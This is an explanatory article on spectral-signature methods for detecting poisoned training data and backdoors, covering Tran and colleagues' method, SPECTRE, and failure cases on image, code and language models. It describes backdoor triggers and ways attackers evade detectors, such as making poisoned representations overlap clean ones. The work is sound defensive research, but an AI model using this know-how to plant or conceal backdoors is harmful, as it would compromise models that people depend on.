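The defender needs an upper bound ε on the share of poisoned examples in a class, but no clean data and no knowledge of the trigger. The steps are:

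1. Train a network on all the data.
2. Take the examples with one label and record each one's representation at a late layer.
3. Subtract the class's average representation from each.
4. Find the top singular vector v of the resulting matrix, which has one row per example. This is the top eigenvector of the class's covariance matrix.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto v, and delete the fraction 1.5ε with the highest scores.
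6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The method scores examples as the basic spectral filter does, but it has no stopping test. It makes a single pass and deletes the same share whether or not the variance along v is unusual. It also deletes from every class, because the defender does not know which label the attacker chose. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. With 500 poisoned images in one class, the procedure deletes about 750 images per class, or 15% of the data, and at least 7,000 of the 7,500 are clean. These deletions seem to do little harm, since the retrained networks in Tran and colleagues' main tests still classified 92–93% of clean test images correctly.

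### Why the signal appears in representations

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. If the trigger is one changed pixel, it moves the image by at most √3, or about 1.7. If 500 of the 5,500 images in a class have this trigger, it adds at most 0.25 to the variance in any direction. By comparison, if the overall brightness of the photographs has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance along the direction in which all pixels brighten together is about 31. The top eigenvector of the raw images' covariance will therefore reflect something like lighting rather than the trigger.

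Tran and colleagues tried their method directly on the images, but the signal was too weak to detect. It was still too weak when they turned off the random flips and shifts normally used in training, which move the trigger around.

A poisoned photograph of a plane might contain an added grey pixel and be labelled "bird". Everything in the picture except the pixel is evidence for "plane", so the network can learn to answer "bird" only if the pixel outweighs the rest. Tran and colleagues argue that the later layers will therefore amplify the pixel, which is the backdoor's trigger. All the poisoned images share this trigger, so training moves their representations in the same direction.

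The defender still has to choose the right direction, because only the projection onto the top singular vector clearly separated clean images from poisoned ones. The lengths of the representations overlapped heavily between the two groups, and so did their projections onto a random vector. The method worked at many of the later layers. Tran and colleagues report results for the second-to-last block of the network because they removed the most poisoned images there on average.

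### Spectral separability

Let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class and W that of the poisoned ones. The class as a whole follows the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW, with mean μ_F, and v is the top eigenvector of its covariance matrix. Tran and colleagues call D and W ε-spectrally separable if there is a cutoff t > 0 such that

- a clean point has |v·(X − μ_F)| > t with probability below ε, and
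- a poisoned point has |v·(X − μ_F)| < t with probability below ε.

Deleting every example with a score beyond t then removes nearly all the poisoned examples and few of the clean ones. Up to a fraction 2ε of the data can lie beyond t, because the definition allows almost as many clean points as poisoned ones to have extreme scores. Deleting a fraction 1.5ε is enough if somewhat fewer clean points have extreme scores than the definition allows.

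Their main lemma gives a condition for separability. Suppose that D and W each have variance at most σ² in every direction. They are ε-spectrally separable if the squared distance between their means is at least

6σ²/ε.

The proof starts from the same decomposition of variance as the certificate lemma. Writing Δ for the difference between the two means,

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first step shows that v points roughly along Δ. In the direction of Δ, the last term alone contributes ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², and the variance along v must be at least as large. But the first two terms contribute at most σ² in any direction, so the variance along v is at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·Δ)². Combining these gives

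(v·Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

If ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε and ε is small, the right-hand side is at least about 5σ²/ε, so the two means are at least 2.2σ/√ε apart along v.

The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the tails of any distribution with a given variance. At most a fraction ε of either group lies further than σ/√ε from its own mean along v, so the two ranges don't overlap if the means are more than 2σ/√ε apart in that direction. Because few points are poisoned, the overall mean μ_F lies close to the clean mean, and the poisoned points therefore have the higher scores.

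The distance between μ_F and the clean mean reduces the slack in this argument. With the constant 6, the argument works for ε up to about 5%, and at 9% it needs a constant of about 7. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants. Their finite-sample version uses 10 instead of 6 and requires on the order of d log n/ε examples.

### Finding points is harder than finding the mean

A mean estimator can safely leave outliers in the data if they lie close to the inliers, but a defender who wants to delete the poisoned examples has to find those outliers too.

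With σ = 1 and 1% corruption, the lemma requires the means to be at least 24.5 apart. If they are only 10 apart, the variance along v is about 2. The spectral filter for inliers of bounded variance, which has a threshold of 2.1, would then stop immediately and leave every poisoned point in the data. These points would shift the estimated mean only slightly, but the network would still learn the trigger from them.

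### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues poisoned photographs from one class by adding a small mark (a pixel, an X or an L) and labelling them as another class. They used eight pairs of classes and varied the mark's shape, colour and position. Each attack added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean images with the target label. Backdoor success is the share of marked test images that the network gives the target label. A network trained only on clean data also makes this mistake occasionally, and the last column gives its share.

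| Target label | Poisoned images added | Success before removal | Poisoned images left | Success after retraining | Success on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

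Removal did not have to be complete, since the second network hardly learned the backdoor even with 57 poisoned bird images still in the data. Removal worked best against the strongest backdoors. Whenever the first network gave the attacker's label to at least 95% of the marked images, no more than four poisoned images remained. This fits the explanation above, since a network that relies heavily on the trigger should also represent it strongly.

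Reviewers of the paper by Tran and colleagues worried that the top singular vector might separate natural subgroups within a class, such as bears and cats in a class of mammals. The published paper includes a test in which cats and dogs form a single class called "pets". The method removed all the poisoned cars labelled "pets" in every run. One reviewer remained unconvinced because the tests did not cover strongly separated subgroups or an attacker who tries to evade the defence.

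### How far apart were the two groups?

Tran and colleagues report the singular values and how far the poisoned images moved the class's mean for two of the backdoors, planes labelled as birds and cars labelled as cats. One can calculate the distance between the clean and poisoned means, which they do not report, and compare it with what the lemma requires.

The calculation depends on the number of poisoned images, which the paper does not state beside these figures. It was almost certainly 500, because Tran and colleagues say that 5% poisoning was too little for these two backdoors to reach 90% success and 10% was enough, and their plots of the representations use 500. The figures also rule out 250, because the reported shift of 6.2 for birds would then put the means 130 apart, and this gap alone would produce a top singular value of about 2,000, above the actual value of 1,613.

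Of the 5,500 images, 500 are poisoned, so ε is 1/11 and the distance between the means is 11 times the shift. The variance is the squared singular value divided by the number of images. The last row uses the top variance of the clean images as σ².

| | Birds and poisoned planes | Cats and poisoned cars |
|---|---|---|
| Top singular value, clean images only | 1,194 | 1,017 |
| Top singular value, with poisoned images | 1,613 | 1,884 |
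| Top variance, clean images only | 285 | 207 |
| Top variance, with poisoned images | 473 | 645 |
| Shift of the mean | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Implied distance between the means | 68 | 81 |
| Distance the lemma requires | 137 | 117 |

Neither case meets the lemma's condition, but removal still worked. These appear to be the bird and cat attacks with 500 images in the earlier table, and the method left only seven poisoned images in one and none in the other. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for much heavier tails than these representations probably have. The means were about 4 and 5.6 clean standard deviations apart, which is more than enough for removal to work if the tails are close to Gaussian.

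### When the clean data vary more than the poison

The method can fail when clean images vary widely in one direction, as in the bird class, where that variance was 285. A smaller batch of poisoned images might add less variance than that in its own direction, and the top singular vector would then reflect ordinary variation among birds.

Suppose the clean representations have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along a second, and that 2.5% of the points are poisoned and lie 10 units out along the second axis. The poisoned points are ten standard deviations from the clean mean on that axis, but they raise the variance along it only to about 3.4. The top eigenvector therefore stays on the first axis, where the poisoned points look normal.

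In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found this problem in most of the attacks they tested. With a one-pixel trigger and 250 poisoned images, the original method removed 103 of the poisoned images, and the backdoor still worked on 88% of test images after retraining. With 125 poisoned images, it removed only clean images, and the backdoor's success rate rose from 63% to 83%.

Whitening the data fixes this by rescaling them so that the clean points have variance 1 in every direction. In the example, the first axis shrinks by a factor of ten and the second does not change. The variances become 1 and 3.4, so the top eigenvector now lies on the axis that separates the poisoned points from the clean ones.

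Whitening requires the covariance matrix of the clean data, which the defender does not have. Using the covariance of all the data would defeat the purpose, because the variance would then be exactly 1 in every direction, including the poisoned one. *SPECTRE* therefore estimates the clean mean and covariance with the robust filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues had tested in 2017:

1. Project the class's representations onto their top k singular vectors.
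2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean points robustly.
3. Replace each point h by Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
4. Compute quantum entropy scores, which combine many high-variance directions, and delete the highest-scoring points. The number deleted is 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples.

*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a theoretical argument for robust whitening. It proves that, in a simplified setting, *SPECTRE* reduces the share of poisoned points enough to prevent the network from learning the backdoor. It also gives cases where filtering without whitening fails because the poisoned points project onto the centre of the clean ones. Filtering after whitening with the ordinary covariance also fails if the filter uses only the top eigenvector, which then points in a random direction. Another version of the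 paper, *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, describes the proof as the first theoretical justification for this kind of filter.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

The representations in Hayase and colleagues' tests had 4,096 dimensions, and each class had only about 5,000 examples. Robust covariance estimation in k dimensions needs on the order of k²/ε² examples, where ε is the fraction corrupted, so the defender has to reduce the dimension first. Even after a reduction to 50 dimensions, the defender would need 250,000 examples at 10% corruption, ignoring constants, so the theorem does not cover the experiments.

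If k is too small, the projection may discard the direction that contains the poison. If k is too large, the projection keeps directions in which the clean data have heavy tails, which makes the covariance estimate inaccurate. Hayase and colleagues therefore run the procedure for every k up to a maximum. After each run, they whiten all the data using the covariance of the remaining points and compute the average quantum entropy score. They pick the k with the highest average, because if a run removed the right points, the poisoned examples should lie far from the rest of the whitened data and raise the average.

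Across their attacks, this rule removed 98.2% of the poisoned examples on average and 87.1% in the worst case. Fixing k at 20 removed 76.5% on average and none in the worst case. The same average score also identified the class under attack in every experiment where the backdoor succeeded more than a third of the time, so the defender does not have to delete images from the other nine classes.

### Results of SPECTRE

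The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image contains one of three different pixels, which spreads the signature over several directions. The attacker uses all three pixels at test time. The periodic attack adds faint stripes to the whole image.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Success with no defence | Removed by original method | Success afterwards | Removed by SPECTRE | Success afterwards |
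|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| Periodic | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 97.6% | 493 | 0.4% |
| Periodic | 125 | 91.2% | 0 | 91.6% | 123 | 0.0% |

Hayase and colleagues also tested label-consistent attacks, in which every poisoned image has its correct label and would pass a human check. The attacker distorts photographs of deer to make them hard to recognise and adds small patches in the corners, so the network learns to rely on the patches. In one version with 125 poisoned images, the original method removed one and *SPECTRE* removed all 125.

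Some experiments left out steps of the defense to test whether they were necessary. Against the periodic attack with 250 poisoned images, quantum entropy scoring removed 2 of them without whitening, 105 after whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 248 after whitening with the robust covariance. Against some label-consistent attacks, the ordinary covariance worked just as well as the robust one. The scoring rule also mattered. In one test with 500 poisoned images, ranking the whitened points by the top eigenvector alone left 118 of them in the data, while quantum entropy scoring left none.

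These results come from a single pair of classes, trucks and deer. On nine other pairs, *SPECTRE* removed at least 118 of 125 poisoned images in the one-pixel attack, but in the three-pixel attack with 125 images it removed fewer than 50 on five of the nine pairs. For dogs and cats it removed only one, and the backdoor's success rate rose from 53% to 67%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poisoned images before the layer they examined. If so, looking at an earlier layer might help.

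*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) studies attacks on methods that compress a large training set into a small synthetic one. In its independent test, *SPECTRE* detected the poisoned samples on some data sets but could not separate them from clean samples on CIFAR-10.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Designers of new attacks now routinely test them against spectral signatures. *CatBack* (2025) found that its attack on tabular data evaded the detector at low poisoning rates, even when the detector was given the true rate. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) reports a spectral score of 0.101 for its own attack on handwritten digits, compared with 0.122 for clean data and 0.205 for an older attack with a fixed patch.

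*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the traces that ten attacks leave in images, representations and network weights, and its results suggest that this contrast is typical. Fixed patches and blended patterns left large traces in the representations. Attacks designed to make poisoned and clean representations overlap left smaller traces, but they also succeeded less consistently.

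Researchers have also applied the method to language and code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual settings were not the best in six of nine attack scenarios on code models. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) found the method unreliable when the poisoned code contains no explicit trigger.

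*From Theory to Practice* (2025) uses spectral scoring to filter the labelled examples in a language model's prompt. The representations come from a separate, general-purpose sentence encoder. This encoder is not trained on the poisoned examples, so there is no reason to expect it to amplify a trigger, and the original argument for a spectral signature does not apply. The filter can find only manipulated texts whose representations are already unusual.

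*GradSentry* (2026) uses a different spectral quantity to filter fine-tuning data for language models. It computes each example's gradient at the model's output layer and measures the entropy of the gradient's spectrum, which is high when the gradient is spread evenly over many directions. Poisoned examples had consistently higher entropy than clean ones, whether training updated all the parameters or only a small added set.

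Other defences use spectral scores as one component. In *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), participants in federated training use spectral scores and clustering to pick out suspicious examples in their own data. Each participant then trains a small generative model to imitate those examples and sends the model to the server. After federated training, the server combines these models, generates imitations of the triggered inputs, and trains the main network to give no confident answer to them. This reduced backdoor success to as little as 3.88%, with accuracy on clean data above 91%. The defence assumes that malicious participants poison their data but otherwise follow the procedure.

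A defender can also edit a network's activations while it is in use, without changing the training data. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small set of inputs that contain the attacker's triggers. It subtracts the average clean activation from each of these inputs' activations and computes the top 18 singular vectors of the differences. For every new input, it removes 78% of the activation's component along those vectors. On networks with two to eight different triggers, this cut the backdoor's success rate from at least 94% to about 2% on average, without retraining.

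In a test with four triggers, removing one direction left backdoor success at 50%, while removing 18 cut it to about 1%. Removing 100 gave no further protection and lowered accuracy on clean images from 94% to 57%. The original spectral signatures method, which uses one direction per class, left backdoor success at 12% to 18% in the same study. The comparison favours the newer method because Chatterjee and colleagues give it examples of the triggers, which Tran and colleagues' defender lacks.

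## When does spectral detection fail on learned representations?

The proof behind spectral signatures requires a class's clean and poisoned representations to lie far apart relative to their spread, but training a network does not guarantee this separation. In one early test, *PiDAn* (2022) deleted the 15% of examples with the highest spectral scores. This removed fewer than half of the poisoned images in ImageNet and fewer than 30% of those in GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. The backdoors still worked after retraining.

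As *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out, every backdoor defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. Spectral detection relies on five assumptions, most of them inherited from robust mean estimation:

- The clean points have a known covariance, or at least a known limit on it.
- The clean points of a class form a single cluster.
- The poisoned points have a different mean.
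- The defender knows ε, the poisoned share, or a good upper bound on it.
- The representation does not depend on the poison.

A neural network can violate any of them.

### Clean data with unknown covariance

Poison stands out only if it adds more variance than the clean data have in any other direction. In the CIFAR-10 bird class, 500 poisoned plane images stood out, but 50 at the same distance would have added only about 46 to the variance, far below the clean birds' top variance of 285.

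In source code, some of the ordinary variation seems to come from program length. Le and colleagues compared the poisoned functions that spectral detection caught with those it missed. With representations from CodeBERT, a language model for code, the missed functions were longer, averaging 164 tokens against 126 for those it caught at 5% poisoning. With CodeT5, a similar model, the missed functions were shorter, averaging 44 tokens against 59. A defender therefore can't reuse one model's length correction with another model.

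### Rare subgroups that resemble poison

A small group of legitimate examples can add variance just as poisoned examples do. Suppose a class has 5,000 images, including 250 old black-and-white photographs that lie 30 units from the rest along one axis and 100 poisoned images that lie 30 units away along a perpendicular axis. Without these two groups, the variance is 1 in every direction. The photographs raise the variance along their axis to about 44, and the poisoned images raise it along theirs to about 19, so the top eigenvector points towards the photographs. A defender who correctly assumes 2% poisoning and deletes the 3% of images farthest from the mean along that eigenvector removes 150 photographs and no poisoned images.

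Whitening does not reliably prevent this, because a robust covariance estimate may treat the photographs as outliers too, and they would then stand out even more after rescaling.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found a natural group of this kind in about 2.3 million captioned web images, a data set for training CLIP models, which represent images and text in the same space. Their detector looks for images far from their nearest neighbours rather than using singular vectors, but it has the same difficulty with unusual clean data. With no planted poison, the highest-scoring images included placeholders for unavailable pictures and 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption.

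Nobody seems to have planted the cakes, but they behaved like a backdoor. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger pattern from a model trained on the data, and adding it to other photographs caused the corresponding misclassification 92% of the time. Deleting the cakes might therefore be sensible. However, a geometric score doesn't indicate intent, and it would be just as high for a rare group worth keeping.

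False alarms can also depend on the random seed used in training. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested activation clustering, which splits each class's representations into two clusters and flags the smaller one. To avoid flagging half of every clean class, Tamang's version ignores clusters that contain more than 35% of the class. In five training runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images that differed only in random seed, it flagged 3.5% and 3.0% of the data in two runs and nothing in the other three.

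Filters that combine several signals can also delete clean examples. The filter in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) deletes image–caption pairs that rank highly on several measures at once. It deleted 5–10% of the examples in unpoisoned data sets drawn from a single source and 20% of those in one that mixed sources. Such losses may be worst for groups with few examples. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) warns of this risk in its own defence, which tracks how the error on each example changes during training. These changes can be erratic for rare classes, so the defence may mistake their examples for poison.

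### Poison without a distinct mean

Some poisoning has no trigger to give the poisoned examples a common feature. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, the attacker replaces secure code in the training data with insecure code that does the same job, leaving the task description unchanged. Spectral detection flagged about 10% of the data even when none of it was poisoned.

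When 20% of examples are poisoned, a random selection would be 20% poisoned on average. With the CodeT5+ model, half of the flagged examples were poisoned, but three quarters of the poisoned examples were not flagged. With CodeBERT, only 3% of the flagged examples were poisoned, so the top direction mostly picked out unusual clean code. Activation clustering was unstable, and one version flagged 61% of an unpoisoned data set.

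The best detector in this study was Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns and does not use representations. At 20% poisoning, it found 62% of the poisoned examples, and 80% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. At 5% poisoning, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones.

The attacker's choice of labels also matters. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studied attacks in which the trigger does not always lead to the same label. In an all-to-all attack, poisoned images from each class receive the label of the next class, and in an untargeted attack they receive random labels. Networks learned these backdoors more slowly than they learned to classify clean images. This weakens the usual argument for a spectral signature, which is that the trigger is an easily learned and reliable clue to one label.

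Attackers can also make poisoned examples resemble clean ones in representation space, and detection then degrades.

### When the poisoned share is unknown or too large

The original method leaves poison behind if the defender's guess at ε is too low and deletes clean data if it is too high. Li and colleagues compared *TraceGuard*, which infers from the data how much to delete, with a version that always deletes 5%. Across five attacks, the fixed version left backdoor success between 59% and 100%, while the adaptive one left at most 3.2%. But choosing the right amount to delete helps only if the ranking is good. When one of these attacks poisoned less than 5% of the data, *TraceGuard* missed the poison at all four poisoning rates tested.

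Le and colleagues suggest a rough way to estimate how much of the training data is poisoned when the test data come from the same suspect source. A model that has learned the backdoor reproduces the attacker's answers on poisoned test examples, which inflates its score. In their experiments, an unpoisoned model scored 17.7 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. Models trained on 10% poisoned data scored about 26 on test data poisoned at the same rate. At 1% poisoning, scores ranged from 17.4 to 19.5, so this check can reveal heavy but not light poisoning.

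Spectral detection depends on the poisoned share of the class, which can be much larger than the poisoned share of the data set. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so if an attacker gives 10% of all the images the same false label, half of the images with that label are poisoned. Tamang tested this case with a small white square as the trigger. The backdoor worked on 97% of test images, but spectral detection was barely better than guessing.

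Tamang measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The reported values understate how well the method works within the poisoned class, because Tamang converted each score to a rank within its class before pooling the classes. The top image of every clean class therefore ties with the top image of the poisoned class. We can calculate the highest AUROC this procedure allows and the AUROC within the poisoned class that the results imply.

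| Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of the target class | Reported AUROC | Highest possible | Implied AUROC within the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 33% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Detection within the class was still good when a third of it was poisoned, but collapsed at one half. Tamang does not explain the collapse, but the geometry of the two means probably explains it. Let Δ be the distance between the clean and poisoned means, and ε the poisoned share of the class. The class's overall mean lies εΔ from the clean mean and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned one. If v points from one mean to the other, the squared distance is about 100 times larger for the poisoned mean when ε is 9%, four times larger when ε is a third, and the same when ε is one half. At one half, the groups differ only in which side of the overall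 mean they are on, and squaring the projections discards that information.

Activation clustering flagged nothing at this level, probably because both clusters exceeded the 35% limit. Tamang also tested chest X-rays, where the poison never made up more than 28% of the target class. The reported AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.89 as poisoning increased, but a perfect ranking within the class would have produced almost the same decline.

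### The network that supplies the representation has learned from the poison

Learned representations do not fit the strong contamination model, in which all but a fraction ε of the points stay unchanged. Let C be the clean examples and P the poisoned ones. Training on both gives a network with parameters θ(C ∪ P), and the representation of any example x depends on x and these parameters. Adding P changes the parameters, so it can change the representation of every clean example even if the attacker edits only a few images.

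The usual proofs would still apply if the clean vectors remained stable after this change. But a defender cannot check that in advance, because the clean examples' covariance depends on a network trained on the poisoned data. Training also makes the representations depend on one another, so guarantees for independent samples do not carry over directly.

This circularity often helps the defender. Tran and colleagues rely on training to amplify the trigger. Training tends to do this, but no theorem guarantees it for realistic networks, and it may not happen in a network that learns the backdoor weakly. Huang and colleagues trained two kinds of image network on data in which the trigger appeared only in correctly captioned pictures. The backdoor worked on 95% of test images with a ResNet-50 and 19% with a vision transformer. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.97 on the ResNet-50's representations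 and 0.71 on the transformer's. Other triggers did not follow this pattern. One backdoor worked only 12% of the time on the transformer but was still easy to detect.

Data that produce a weak signal in one network may still be unsafe for another, because the second network may learn the same backdoor well. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 even if the final model will have a different architecture.

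One way to avoid the circularity is to use a representation trained on other data. *TraceGuard* uses fixed, publicly available image and text encoders. Since these have not learned the trigger, the filter looks for patterns across the whole data set, such as phrases that recur in the captions of very different images. In 19 attack settings, it removed 98.4% of the poison on average, along with 5.4% of the clean data. Backdoor success after training was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 settings. The results varied with the encoder, and attackers who knew the method could sometimes defeat it.

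### How much do the settings matter?

Spectral detection had a poor record on code, and Le and colleagues tested how far its settings were to blame. They fine-tuned models to write short summaries of Python functions. Every poisoned function carried the same false summary, which described it as loading safely from disk. The study covered three types of trigger:

- **Fixed:** the attacker inserts the same piece of dead code, which never affects the program's result, or the same new name.
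- **Grammatical:** a set of rules generates varied pieces of dead code.
- **Adaptive:** the changes depend on the function being poisoned.

Each type of backdoor poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, giving nine scenarios. Without a defence, the backdoor worked 100% of the time in all nine.

Le and colleagues tried 28 settings of the detector in each scenario. They took representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5, scored examples on 1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50 singular vectors, and deleted 10% or 15% of the data. The 252 combinations of setting and scenario took 1,260 hours on A100 GPUs. Earlier work on code usually used ten singular vectors and deleted 1.5 times the poisoned share. The table gives the backdoor's success rate after deletion and retraining.

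| Trigger | Poisoned share | Usual settings | Best settings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the usual settings were suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios and that better ones lowered backdoor success by an average of 41.67 percentage points. The table shows a lower success rate in only five scenarios, with an average drop of 50 points. Including a sixth scenario with no improvement gives their average. The clearest case is the grammatical trigger at 5%, where the usual settings left the backdoor fully intact and better ones almost eliminated it.

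These improvements are upper limits on what a defender could expect, because Le and colleagues found the best settings by retraining a model for each one and measuring whether the known trigger still worked. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do this. No single setting was best in every case, and against the grammatical trigger at 10%, even the best of the 28 settings had almost no effect.

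The number of singular vectors mattered most when there was little poison. At 1% poisoning, average backdoor success was 98% with one to three vectors and 11% with ten or more. This may be because the direction of a small amount of poison ranks well below the top singular vectors. At 5% and 10% poisoning, fewer vectors did better on average by only 6 and 2 points, well within the margins of error. Any real difference might come from the extra vectors adding ordinary variation to the scores.

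A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer language model for code, with 1.5 billion parameters and 1% poisoning. Raising the number of vectors from 10 to 50 lowered backdoor success from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and from 100% to 50% for the grammatical one. The fixed trigger still worked every time. These percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so they could come from as few as eight test examples, and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

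### Why the share of poison removed is a poor guide

Retraining a model for every setting takes a lot of compute, so researchers often compare settings by recall, the share of the poisoned examples that the detector removes. Le and colleagues found that recall poorly predicted the defence's success against the backdoor, with a rank correlation of 0.31 over all the experiments and close to zero at 5% and 10% poisoning. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the settings in the same order.) They propose using the negative predictive value, the share of the remaining data that is clean, whose correlation with success was 0.76.

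The difference between the two measures is easier to see in a formula. If a share p of the data is poisoned, and the detector deletes a share r of the data with recall R, the poisoned share of what remains is

p(1 − R) / (1 − r).

The negative predictive value is one minus the poisoned fraction of the remaining data. Recall doesn't depend on how much of the data was poisoned at the start. If a filter deletes r = 15% of the data and removes 80% of the poison, the remaining data is 0.24% poisoned if p was 1%, and 2.4% poisoned if p was 10%. Recall also rises as more data is deleted, even at random. On average, deleting 15% of the data at random gives higher recall than deleting 10%, but neither makes the remaining data cleaner.

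When p and r are both fixed, the two measures rank settings identically. The proposed measure therefore offers no advantage to someone choosing how many singular vectors to use on a single data set with a fixed amount to delete. Computing either measure also requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so both measures are useful mainly to researchers who planted the poison.

Even the share of poison left behind does not determine whether a backdoor survives. With 5% of the data poisoned and 15% deleted, the best settings left the data 99.83% clean for the fixed trigger, 99.69% for the grammatical trigger and 99.67% for the adaptive one, yet backdoor success was highest for the fixed trigger. In one attack on image–caption data, *TraceGuard* removed 91% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, slightly more often than without a defence. When Li and colleagues removed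 all of the poison, success fell to 1.6%.

### Comparisons on language models

*GradSentry* compares its gradient-based filter with two clustering methods, using Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The researchers fine-tuned it to answer questions, with 10% of the training data poisoned. CUBE clusters the hidden representations of a small encoder, and GraCeFul clusters gradients. On the WebQA question set, all three methods reduced backdoor success to zero against four types of trigger, but they deleted very different examples. The shares in the last column follow from the published accuracy scores.

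| Method | What it examines | Poison removed | Share of deleted examples that were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | Representations | 100% | About two thirds |
| GraCeFul | Gradients, by clustering | 89–90% | Almost none |
| *GradSentry* | Gradients, one example at a time | 100% | Slightly under half |

CUBE wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean data, and the retrained model answered questions correctly up to five percentage points less often than the undefended one. GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poison but still removed the backdoor. *GradSentry* reports that its method works when anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data is poisoned. The method scores each example separately, so the poison does not need to be a minority.

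### How defenders have responded

Whitening with a robust covariance estimate has the strongest experimental support of the repairs that keep the spectral approach. *SPECTRE* used it to find poison that the original method missed almost entirely. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, also credits robust estimates with improving detection when the spectral signal is weak, but adds that triggers that vary between examples may leave no strong signature to amplify. Whitening also cannot reveal poison that a network represents just like clean data at the chosen layer.

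Hou and colleagues address that last problem by examining every hidden layer. They found that poisoned and clean examples separate at different layers depending on the attack, so any fixed choice of layer will sometimes be wrong. Their method, *FLARE*, takes an unusually high or low activation from each of the network's feature maps and combines these into a new representation. It then divides the data set into two clusters and treats the more stable one as poisoned, because examples with the same trigger tend to form a compact group. They report that this worked against 22 attacks, including all-to-all and untargeted ones. The rule could still flag a compact natural group, such as the birthday cakes, as poisoned.

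Other defences add a second detector. Wehbi and colleagues paired spectral scores with activation clustering because some poisoned examples are not strong spectral outliers. Tamang's combination of the two raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.81 to 0.96 when a third of the target class was poisoned. When half the class was poisoned, both detectors failed and the combination was no better than the spectral score alone.

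Poisoning only 0.01% of the data is enough to implant a backdoor in a CLIP model, and there are no class labels to divide the data into smaller groups. At that level, Tran and colleagues' lemma would require the clean and poisoned means to be about 245 standard deviations apart. Instead of using the covariance, Huang and colleagues draw random batches of images and measure how far each image lies from its nearest neighbours in the batch. A batch of about 1,000 will rarely contain more than one poisoned image, so a poisoned image has no similar ones nearby and looks isolated. With a ResNet-50, AUROC was at least 0.97 for every attack they tried. Deleting the most isolated 10% of the data and retraining cut backdoor success to below 1% for all but two of the attacks, with little effect on accuracy.

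## Does an accurate mean guarantee a safe model?

An accurate mean does not guarantee a safe model. A defence based on robust statistics might aim for any of three results:

- The estimated mean is close to the mean of the clean data.
- The defender has removed the poisoned examples.
- The trained model behaves well, including on inputs that contain a trigger.

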